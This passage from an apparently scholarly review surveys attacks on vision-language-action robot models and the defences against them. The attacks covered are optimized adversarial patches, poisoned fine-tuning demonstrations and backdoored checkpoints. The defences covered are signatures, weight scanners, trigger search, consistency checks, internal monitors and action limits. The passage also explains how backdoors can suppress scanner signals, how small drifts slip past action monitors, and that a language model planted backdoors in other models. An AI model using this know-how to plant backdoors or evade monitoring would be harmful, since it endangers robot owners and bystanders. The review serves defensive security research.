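These rates need some discounting because Puthumanaillam and colleagues counted only scenes in which the robot could already do both tasks when asked plainly. For OpenVLA, between 46% and 69% of scenes qualified, so the 91.8% success rate corresponds to between 42% and 64% of all scenes if the attack achieves nothing in the rest. The attacker also rehearses in the scene under attack, trying many texts until one works, whereas a backdoor has to work in scenes its author never saw.

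In October, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, reached a similar goal through the camera. Older targeted attacks computed a patch from fixed recordings of the attacker's task. Once the patch moved the arm off the recorded path, the recordings no longer showed what the arm should do next. Ye and colleagues instead run the robot with the current patch, collect the images it reaches and recompute the patch for those. In simplified form, each round lowers

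$$\sum_{o\in O_\delta} \mathcal{L}\Big(\pi_\theta(o\oplus\delta,\ \ell_{\text{user}}),\ \pi_\theta(o,\ \ell_{\text{attacker}})\Big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch, $O_\delta$ is the set of images selected from the latest run, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two predictions are. The left-hand prediction is what the model does when it sees the patch and receives the user's instruction. The right-hand prediction is what the same model would do from the same position if it were openly given the attacker's instruction. The method concentrates on the point where the attacker's task stalls, but keeps the earlier steps in the sum so that a new patch doesn't undo them.

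In simulated trials on layouts not used to compute the attack, a patch covering about 3.5% of the image made robots complete the attacker's task 50.6% of the time, averaged over five models. Faint changes to the whole image did so 75.9% of the time, and random noise never did. In 8 of 15 trials on a real SO-101 arm, a printed patch on the wall made the robot pick up a watch when told to pick up a toy bee. This rate is close to BackdoorVLA's 50%, though the arm and tasks were different and there were only a few trials.

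Input manipulation can make a robot carry out a chosen task fairly often if the attacker has the model's weights and can do practice runs. Ye and colleagues needed about 50 practice runs for each pair of tasks, and each patch was made for one model and one pair. On a variant of the model with different inputs and no written reasoning, the patches succeeded in at most 12% of trials. For the one reasoning model they tested, rewording the user's instruction cut the success rate on new layouts from 53.6% to 17.2%.

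The original claim still holds only as a limit on skill. In the formula above, the attacked model imitates its own behaviour under another instruction, so it has nothing useful to imitate if it can't do the attacker's task. The text attack has the same limit because it uses the model's own response to the attacker's instruction as a guide. Attacks during training have no such limit in principle. GoBA may come closest to showing this, since its poisoned demonstrations taught robots to pick up an object that was missing from the clean demonstrations. But a capable model might have been able to pick up the object without the poisoned training if instructed to. A convincing test would first show that the clean model can't do the attacker's task, then plant a backdoor that makes the model do it.

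### Stage or entry point

Liu and colleagues classify attacks by the first trust boundary that an attacker breaks. For defending a robot in use, this is usually more useful than classifying them by stage. "Deployment-stage" covers a misleading sign, a laser, a false memory and a forged network message, so knowing only the stage gives the owner little idea where to look.

During development, the advantage largely disappears. Liu and colleagues group training data, fine-tuning examples, checkpoints and third-party components into a single attack surface, so a publisher who alters weights and a contractor who alters recordings get the same label. Neither the stage nor the surface distinguishes them, so the threat model has to specify what the attacker changed.

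The entry point doesn't always imply the stage. An attacker can poison the examples in a planner's prompt before or after launch, and the entry point is the same in both cases. The timing affects what the owner can conclude from an inspection at launch. It also affects recovery after an accident. Gong and colleagues point out that blocking a dangerous movement doesn't remove a poisoned checkpoint, and the robot may try the same movement again. For attacks on a robot in use, the entry point is the more useful of the two to include in a threat model, but adding the stage takes only a few words.

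### Four people and a warehouse arm

In an invented example, a warehouse downloads an open VLA and pays a contractor to record 500 demonstrations of sorting parcels. Its own staff fine-tune the model and keep the fine-tuned version private. The model controls a robot arm beside a corridor that visitors use, and customers with an account can send it instructions over the internet. Each of the four people below might want the arm to misplace a parcel.

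| | Model publisher | Contractor | Visitor | Remote user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Published weights | Fine-tuning demonstrations | Signs, objects or patches in the camera's view | Instructions |
| Access | Writes the base weights; can't see the warehouse's data or final model | Writes training data; can read the base weights but not the final ones | Controls part of the scene; can read the base weights but not the final ones | Sends instructions and perhaps sees the results; can read the base weights |
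| Timing | Before the download | While recording | While the arm is running | Whenever the account works |
| Need to be present | No, unless the trigger needs placing | During recording; later only if the trigger needs placing | Yes, at least to leave something behind | No |
| Reach | Every robot built on the checkpoint in which the backdoor survives | Robots trained on these recordings | Arms that can see the object | Arms that the account can command |
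| Traces left | The published file, with the change buried in its weights | The recordings, if the warehouse keeps them | The object, camera images and security footage | Instruction logs tied to an account |

Keeping the final weights private makes it harder for the visitor to make a precise patch, because the visitor can compute one only on the public model. Ye and colleagues found poor transfer, which suggests that such a patch would seldom redirect the arm to a chosen task, though it might still make the arm fail. If the warehouse had run the public checkpoint unchanged, the visitor would have had the weights that Ye and colleagues' attack requires, but would still have needed to know the instruction and practise on a similar set-up.

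If nothing restricts the instructions, the remote user can simply ask for the parcel to go to the wrong place. Altering a few characters instead would make the attack look like a typing error in the log. A stranger who reached the arm through an exposed network service would be a different attacker, with a different entry point and no account name in the log.

The contractor has to choose a trigger with the later stage in mind. In the *AttackVLA* tests on LIBERO-Goal, an object alone set off OpenVLA's backdoor in 5.3% of trials, while a phrase alone did so every time. Those tasks share a scene, so the model probably relied on the instruction to tell them apart. On similar tasks in the warehouse, a contractor who relied on a visitor to bring in an object might achieve almost nothing, but a contractor with a customer account could supply the phrase.

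Now suppose the arm drops a crate of glassware as a visitor in a patterned red helmet walks past. The visitor would look responsible on security footage, but may be the only innocent person of the four. The staff could repeat the scene with a plain red helmet. If the arm still drops crates, the printed pattern isn't the cause, and the helmet may be a trigger. They could then fine-tune the public checkpoint again on recordings from someone else. If the drops stop, the backdoor more likely came from the contractor's data, and if they continue, from the published weights. The staff would need many trials to tell either result from the arm's ordinary errors, and the new fine-tuning might weaken a publisher's backdoor enough that they wrongly clear the publisher.

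None of this is possible if the warehouse has deleted the recordings or never noted which checkpoint it downloaded. However, Gong and colleagues warn that exhaustive logs of what a robot saw and did can threaten privacy, and in this corridor the logs would include footage of every visitor.

### The minimum a threat model should state

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of targeted patches, gives a good example of a short, usable threat model. Its attacker can place one patch in the robot's view but can't change the weights, training data, robot state or instruction. Listing what the attacker can't do takes one sentence and rules out most misreadings. The attacker's goal is to make the robot take a chosen action whenever the patch is visible. The study also distinguishes an attacker who has the victim model's gradients from one who can only submit inputs and read the predicted actions.

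For attacks at either stage, a threat model should state at least the following:

- **Stage and version:** which version of the model the attack affects, and whether the first change comes before or after that version goes into use.
- **Entry point:** the first thing the attacker changes, named specifically (a fine-tuning recording, not "the supply chain").
- **Powers:** what the attacker can read and what the attacker can write, listed separately, along with any queries or practice runs.
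- **Conditions in use:** what must be present for the attack to work, who supplies it, and whether anyone has to be near the robot.
- **Goal and measure:** what the robot should do, how the study counts success, and how often the same thing happens without the attack.
- **Reach:** which robots the attack could affect, after what further training, and what the attacker must repeat for each one.

For the warehouse's contractor, a complete statement could be this short:

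> The attacker replaces up to 20 of the 500 demonstrations before the first version of the model runs. They can read the public checkpoint but can't see or change the fine-tuned weights or the training run. The attacker wants the arm to put parcels on the wrong belt when a common object is in view. Staff bring the object into view by chance, and the attacker never returns to the site. The attack succeeds if, with the object in view, the arm puts parcels on the wrong belt more often than it would with a model trained only on clean demonstrations. The attack affects every arm that runs the resulting model.

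## Defences at each stage

A threat model helps an owner choose between defences. The warehouse could screen recordings to guard against its contractor and check camera images to guard against its visitor, but neither measure would do much against the other person. Limits on the arm's movements seem to apply more generally, since all four people in the example want the arm to do something wrong.

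### Screening recordings and checkpoints

The earliest defence is to record where each demonstration came from and inspect it before training. This changes only the training set and doesn't slow the robot, but it takes staff time. One person could watch the contractor's 500 one-minute recordings in a little over eight hours, but a million would take about 16,700 hours.

Watching the demonstrations would probably expose ones like GoBA's, in which the arm visibly picks up the wrong object. It could miss the gripper attack of Xu, Li and colleagues, which alters a few recorded commands but not the movement in the images. Comparing the commands with the arm's measured motion would be a better check for that attack.

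The easiest check on a downloaded checkpoint is a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the digest. A digital signature links the digest to a publisher. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), in which a language model planted backdoors in other language models by editing their weights, recommends signed records of how each checkpoint was built, because ordinary benchmarks missed the edits. The user needs only the file and the publisher's public key, and the check doesn't reduce the robot's skill or speed.

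A signature protects against someone swapping the file on its way to the user. But it only proves where the file came from, so it doesn't protect against a publisher who signs a poisoned checkpoint, either deliberately or after unknowingly training on poisoned data. Tanveer describes this as a gap between authenticating a checkpoint's source and establishing how the checkpoint behaves.

Scanning the weights before the robot runs might close part of that gap, provided the user can read them. The evidence so far comes from language and vision-language models and is mixed. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an AI agent read-only access to the weights, and the agent flagged every backdoored model and no clean one. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), a similar audit by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 called 47 of 114 tampered checkpoints clean. A detector trained on features of the weights did better, catching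 91% of tampered checkpoints while wrongly flagging about 10% of clean ones.

That false-alarm rate is a serious problem if backdoors are rare. If one checkpoint in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about one flagged checkpoint in 100 would contain one. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored, but gave the fifth the same "suspicious" verdict as all 17 clean models, so users can't tell from that verdict whether a model has a backdoor.

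Attackers can also adapt to a scanner. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that a scan can often rank part of a language model's trigger phrase first among 49,152 tokens, without running the model. But an attacker who knows the test can suppress the signal during training without weakening the backdoor. Robot backdoors show the same pattern. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) report that an anomaly detector's catch rate fell from 96–98% on older attacks to 1–18% on their new ones.

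### Searching for triggers and repairing weights

An owner who suspects a backdoor can use software to search for its trigger, an image change that consistently makes the model misbehave, and then train the model to ignore that change. This defence requires access to the model's weights.

*When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, on a poisoned OpenVLA model. In four real grasping tasks, the attack used a checkerboard in view to trigger a dangerous movement, such as striking a teddy bear. Averaged over the tasks, the attack succeeded in 93% of trials with no defence, 75% with UNICORN and 62% with BTI-DBF. Task success without the checkerboard fell from 82.5% with no defence to 72.5% with UNICORN and 75.0% with BTI-DBF.

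Even when the dangerous movement stopped, the robot seldom did its intended task. On a second model, DexGraspVLA, the robot completed the correct action in 8% of triggered trials with UNICORN and 18% with BTI-DBF. Both methods came from work on image classifiers, where the attacker's target is one of a fixed list of labels. A robot can fail in far more ways, and a BadVLA backdoor has no attacker-chosen action for them to search for.

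A defender can repair a model's weights without finding the trigger. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared OpenVLA's modules with a clean base checkpoint and restored the 20% that had changed most. They tested the same two backdoors against image compression, added noise and their own defence, TrustVLA. Attack success here is the share of the defended robot's trigger-free success rate that is lost when the trigger is in view.

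| Defence | BadVLA: attack success left | INFUSE: attack success left | Clean success on LIBERO-Long (BadVLA model, INFUSE model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 94.0%, 92.6% |
| JPEG compression | 100% | 100% | 91.4%, 87.8% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 85.0%, 85.0% |
| Restoring changed modules | 99.9% | 60.1% | 90.4%, 89.2% |
| TrustVLA | 7.0% | 2.2% | 92.8%, 92.4% |

Compressing input images or adding noise to them requires no access to the model, but these defences lowered clean success on the long tasks and did not weaken either backdoor. A model can presumably still recognise a learned trigger in a degraded image, just as it can still recognise other objects.

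Restoring modules worked unevenly against INFUSE, leaving 21% of the attack's effect on LIBERO-Spatial and 99% on LIBERO-Goal. This defence also requires a clean original, which a user who downloaded a poisoned base model doesn't have. Fine-pruning, which disables suspicious parts of the network, did worse. On LIBERO-Spatial, the pruned INFUSE model failed all 500 clean trials.

### Adversarial training

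Adversarial training prepares a model for manipulated inputs by including them in its training. In general form, the developer solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o\oplus\delta,\ \ell),\ a\big)\Big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of manipulations $\delta$ the developer anticipates and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model departs from the correct action $a$. The inner step finds the most damaging manipulation, and the outer step trains the model to act correctly despite it. The developer needs the weights, the demonstrations and a good deal of computing time, but the finished model runs no slower.

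Lu, Chen and colleagues proposed adversarial training against the sensor attacks they had studied, including lasers and ultrasound. Liu and colleagues list it among defences tested both in simulation and on real robots. Its benefit probably depends on what information the attack leaves in the image. A model could learn to work around coloured strips, but no training can recover a cup from an image that a laser has whitened out. In that case, the model could at most learn to stop, unless the robot has another sensor.

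Some defences fine-tune the vision encoder so that an adversarial patch can't draw the model's attention away from the task. Liu and colleagues report 2,000 real-world trials of one such method, VLAGuard. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, object that this kind of training may not work against unfamiliar attacks or on different architectures.

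Adversarial training is therefore a development-stage defence against deployment-stage attacks. It offers little assurance against a backdoor, because the owner can't deliberately include an unknown trigger in $\Delta$.

### Checking the camera against the joints

Wang, Xu and Li's own defence, from November 2026, looks for contradictions between what the model sees and the readings from sensors in the robot's joints, known as proprioception. A patch can make the model see an arm in the wrong place, but it can't change those readings.

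From the joint angles, the shape of the arm and the camera's calibration, the software calculates which parts of the image should contain the arm. It then compares the vision encoder's features at each position with typical arm features and typical background features. If $w_k$ is the resulting weight on position $k$ as a likely part of the arm, and $d_k$ its distance from the nearest place where the arm should be, the inconsistency score is

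$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\, d_k^2}$$

with the weights adding up to one. A high score triggers an alarm. The software then traces which pixels raised the score and makes the encoder ignore those areas until the score falls or it has hidden as much as it is allowed to.

The owner needs access to the encoder's features and gradients, a calibrated camera and 1,000 clean frames for each group of tasks, but no examples of attacks. At the chosen thresholds, the check caught an average of 97.8% of attacked frames for OpenVLA and 93.8% for $\pi_0$, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames. On LIBERO, the seven patches and a pasted-in picture of a second arm had cut OpenVLA's success rate to 10% or less. The defence raised this to between 40% and 75%, depending on the attack and task group. Success without an attack changed by at most three percentage points in either direction.

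In a small but encouraging real-robot test, an arm told to put a toy duck in a bowl succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 of 20 with one, and 16 of 20 with both the patch and the defence.

Much simpler detectors also do well against patches. One that flags images whose features lie far from those of clean images had an average AUROC of at least 0.94 for every patch on OpenVLA. (AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random attacked frame a higher score than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) The new method's advantage was clearest for the picture of a second arm, where it scored 0.97 and the simple detector scored 0.78.

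Wang, Xu and Li call the method lightweight but do not report how much delay it adds. After an alarm, the software calculates gradients for 16 noisy copies of the image and then re-runs the encoder repeatedly, so an attack that no longer misleads the robot probably still slows it. A bumped camera can also trigger the alarm, which is useful for maintenance, but the bump could be mistaken for an attack.

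They also tried patches designed to evade the check. As the patches became harder to detect, they became weaker, eventually doing no more harm than random noise. This is good evidence that the check works against the kind of attack tested. The paper acknowledges that the check would miss an attack that makes the model mistake a cup for a bowl but leaves its view of the arm intact. The check might also miss most backdoors. In a State Backdoor, for example, the camera and the joint sensors agree because the arm really is in the trigger position.

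*CertVLA* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee against patches up to a fixed size. It applies a set of masks to the image, chosen so that at least one must hide the whole patch wherever it is, and compares the actions the model predicts under pairs of masks. If the predictions pass this test, the patch can't have changed the chosen action by more than a known amount. The guarantee covers consistency, not success, because a model with too little of the scene in view may be consistently wrong. Wang, Xu and Li describe the time taken by the repeated predictions as a substantial overhead.

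The proof behind CertVLA requires only that the differences between the attacked image and the clean one be confined to a small region. It doesn't assume that the model is free of backdoors, so the guarantee should also apply to a backdoor with a small visual trigger, which the masks would hide just as they hide a patch. The guarantee would not apply to a backdoor triggered by a phrase or a starting position.

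### Monitoring internal signals

TrustVLA monitors the model's computations instead of checking the image directly. Fu, Guo and colleagues found that when a BadVLA or INFUSE trigger was in view, the model's uncertainty became unusually uniform across the image. The monitor learns the normal range of its signals from clean episodes and flags frames outside that range. It then looks for a small area, at most about 6% of the image, whose removal returns the signals to normal. If it finds one, it fills the area in from its surroundings. If not, the robot can stop.

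TrustVLA's monitor detected the trigger in 3,989 of 4,000 LIBERO episodes and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean ones. On a real arm running a poisoned $\pi_{0.5}$, the trigger cut success to 1 in 30 trials on each of two tasks. TrustVLA raised this to 15 and 24 of 30, compared with 17 and 28 when no trigger was present.

The owner must host the model and be able to read its internal signals. On clean frames, monitoring added an average of 6 to 21 milliseconds to a prediction that took a little over 100 milliseconds. The search for the trigger ran on 3–8% of frames in triggered episodes, and judging from the reported averages, each search took around 0.4 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for an arm placing bowls but too long for one working beside people.

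Bera, a defence by Li, Fu and colleagues, takes a similar approach and also needs a separately trained program to redraw suspicious parts of the image. It cut the average attack success rate on OpenVLA from 93% to 5% and lowered the clean success rate by 2.5 points. It was less effective when the trigger was a red bottle cap that suited the scene. Neither defence can help when there is nothing in the image to erase, as when the trigger is a phrase. If the trigger is part of an object the robot needs for the task, Fu, Guo and colleagues suggest stopping the robot.

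Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, monitor internal signals for a different purpose, to catch harmful instructions and jailbreaks. They first run the model on many sentences about single concepts, such as "knife" or "gasoline", and find the direction in its internal state that corresponds to each. When the robot is in use, the software expresses the current state $h$ as a combination of these directions with weights $z_i$, and calculates

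$$s(h) = \sum_{i} c_i\,|z_i|$$

where $c_i$ is a harmfulness score that a language model gave the concept in advance. If $s(h)$ passes a threshold, the software weakens the riskiest concepts and lets the task continue. Wen and colleagues report that this cut attack success by over 70% while maintaining task success, without retraining.

This defence suits attacks whose goal involves something recognisably dangerous. It has little to detect if a remote user tells the warehouse arm to put an ordinary parcel on the wrong belt. It might also interfere with legitimate work, such as a garage robot moving a gasoline can, because the score rises with the concept's presence whatever the robot's task.

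Published tests of these defences each cover attacks from only one stage. TrustVLA and Bera were tested only against backdoors, the joint check only against manipulated images, and SAFE-Dict against harmful instructions and jailbreaks. It is unclear whether anyone has tested a single defence against attacks from both stages. The attack framework of Li, Zhao and colleagues would be a good starting point for such a test.

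### Limits on plans and actions

Liu and colleagues describe systems that turn safety rules into formal logic and delete any step of a planner's output that breaks one. Other systems they describe use a second language model to judge the plan. Both kinds of check need access to the plan and an accurate description of the scene. Nobody can write a rule for every danger, and false information that misleads the first model may also mislead the second.

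A VLA usually has no written plan, so the check has to examine its actions. A common method replaces the model's action $a_t$ with the nearest permitted one:

$$\tilde a_t = \arg\min_{a'\,\in\,\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s_t)} \lVert a' - a_t\rVert^2$$

Here $s_t$ is the robot's estimated state and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s_t)$ is the set of actions that keep it within limits on speed, force and position. The owner can enforce these limits without the model's weights. Simple geometric checks can run at every step, but a large model that interprets the scene is often too slow for that. Liu and colleagues suggest running the geometric checks constantly and the large model occasionally. Tight limits reduce task success, because the robot stops or detours when nothing is wrong.

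### Whether an action monitor makes the stage irrelevant

For some harms, the stage of an attack doesn't matter to an owner who checks every action, because every physical attack has to affect what the robot does. A limit that keeps the arm from entering the corridor at high speed protects visitors equally well from a poisoned checkpoint, a printed patch and an ordinary software fault, and the owner doesn't need to know the cause in advance.

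A monitor that checks only a robot's speeds and positions will miss many attacks, because they need no forbidden movement. Putting a parcel on the wrong belt takes the same speeds and positions as putting it on the right one, and the correct movement may change from day to day. To detect the error, the monitor needs the parcel's correct destination from a source the attacker hasn't altered, and it then has to duplicate much of the model's work.

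An attack can also use small errors to get past a limit on how far the gripper moves per step. Suppose the limit is one centimetre. If the policy doesn't correct the drift, an attack that adds two millimetres to each of 20 steps shifts the gripper by four centimetres, enough to miss a cup, while every step stays well below the limit.

Some attackers want to stop the robot from working. Liu and colleagues describe attacks that freeze a robot or repeatedly trigger its safety responses, and a strict monitor is easier to trigger. Blocking a dangerous movement a hundred times a day keeps people safe, but it also leaves the warehouse unable to use the robot arm.

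An action monitor is worth having against any attacker, but its alarm doesn't show what to repair, which depends on the stage of the attack. Staff can remove an adversarial patch, but a poisoned checkpoint stays in every arm that runs it, and its next trigger may cause a movement within the allowed limits. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about poisoned memories and forged scene descriptions, which a monitor may fail to recognise even when it stops their immediate effect.

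### Where defence research is concentrated

Researchers have put most of their effort into the later stages. Liu and colleagues counted 58 attack records and 61 defence records up to August 2026 and assigned each to one or more of their attack surfaces.

| Attack surface | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Action, code and tool interfaces | 29 | 46 |
| Task planning and goals | 17 | 22 |
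| Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Execution control and availability | 5 | 18 |
| Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| Middleware, network and external services | 6 | 2 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 |

Three quarters of the defences cover the action interface. Liu and colleagues say this is because engineers prefer a last barrier that works even when they can't trust the model. They also warn that these counts measure academic attention, not danger. Actions and camera images are easy to test on standard benchmarks, whereas a company's update server or a robot's long-term memory is not.

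The 12 supply-chain defences leave gaps at the development stage. Judging by Liu and colleagues' descriptions, only three deal specifically with backdoors: TrustVLA, Bera and a check on the format of a model's output commands. All three work while the robot is in use. Most of the other nine change how developers train or combine models to make them safer or more robust. None of the 12 appears to screen demonstrations or inspect a downloaded checkpoint, which are the first two defences the warehouse would need.

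### Duties under the EU AI Act

EU law covers attacks at both stages. Article 15 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against people who exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. The article defines model poisoning as tampering with pretrained components used in training, so a manufacturer that fine-tunes a downloaded checkpoint would have to consider whether someone had altered it. The measures should prevent and detect such attacks as well as limit their effects, so an action monitor alone would be a weak response.

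The Act treats only some robots as high-risk. One main way for a robot's AI to qualify is to be a safety component of a product such as machinery, or to be such a product itself, if the law also requires an outside body to assess that product. A VLA that only sorts parcels, while a separate conventional controller keeps people safe, might not be high-risk. The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as safety components in critical infrastructure, which could cover some robots.

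The Act was originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On either timetable, Article 15 does not yet bind the maker of a robot that is high-risk only as machinery. A manufacturer planning for these rules needs the current amended text, not the 2024 version.
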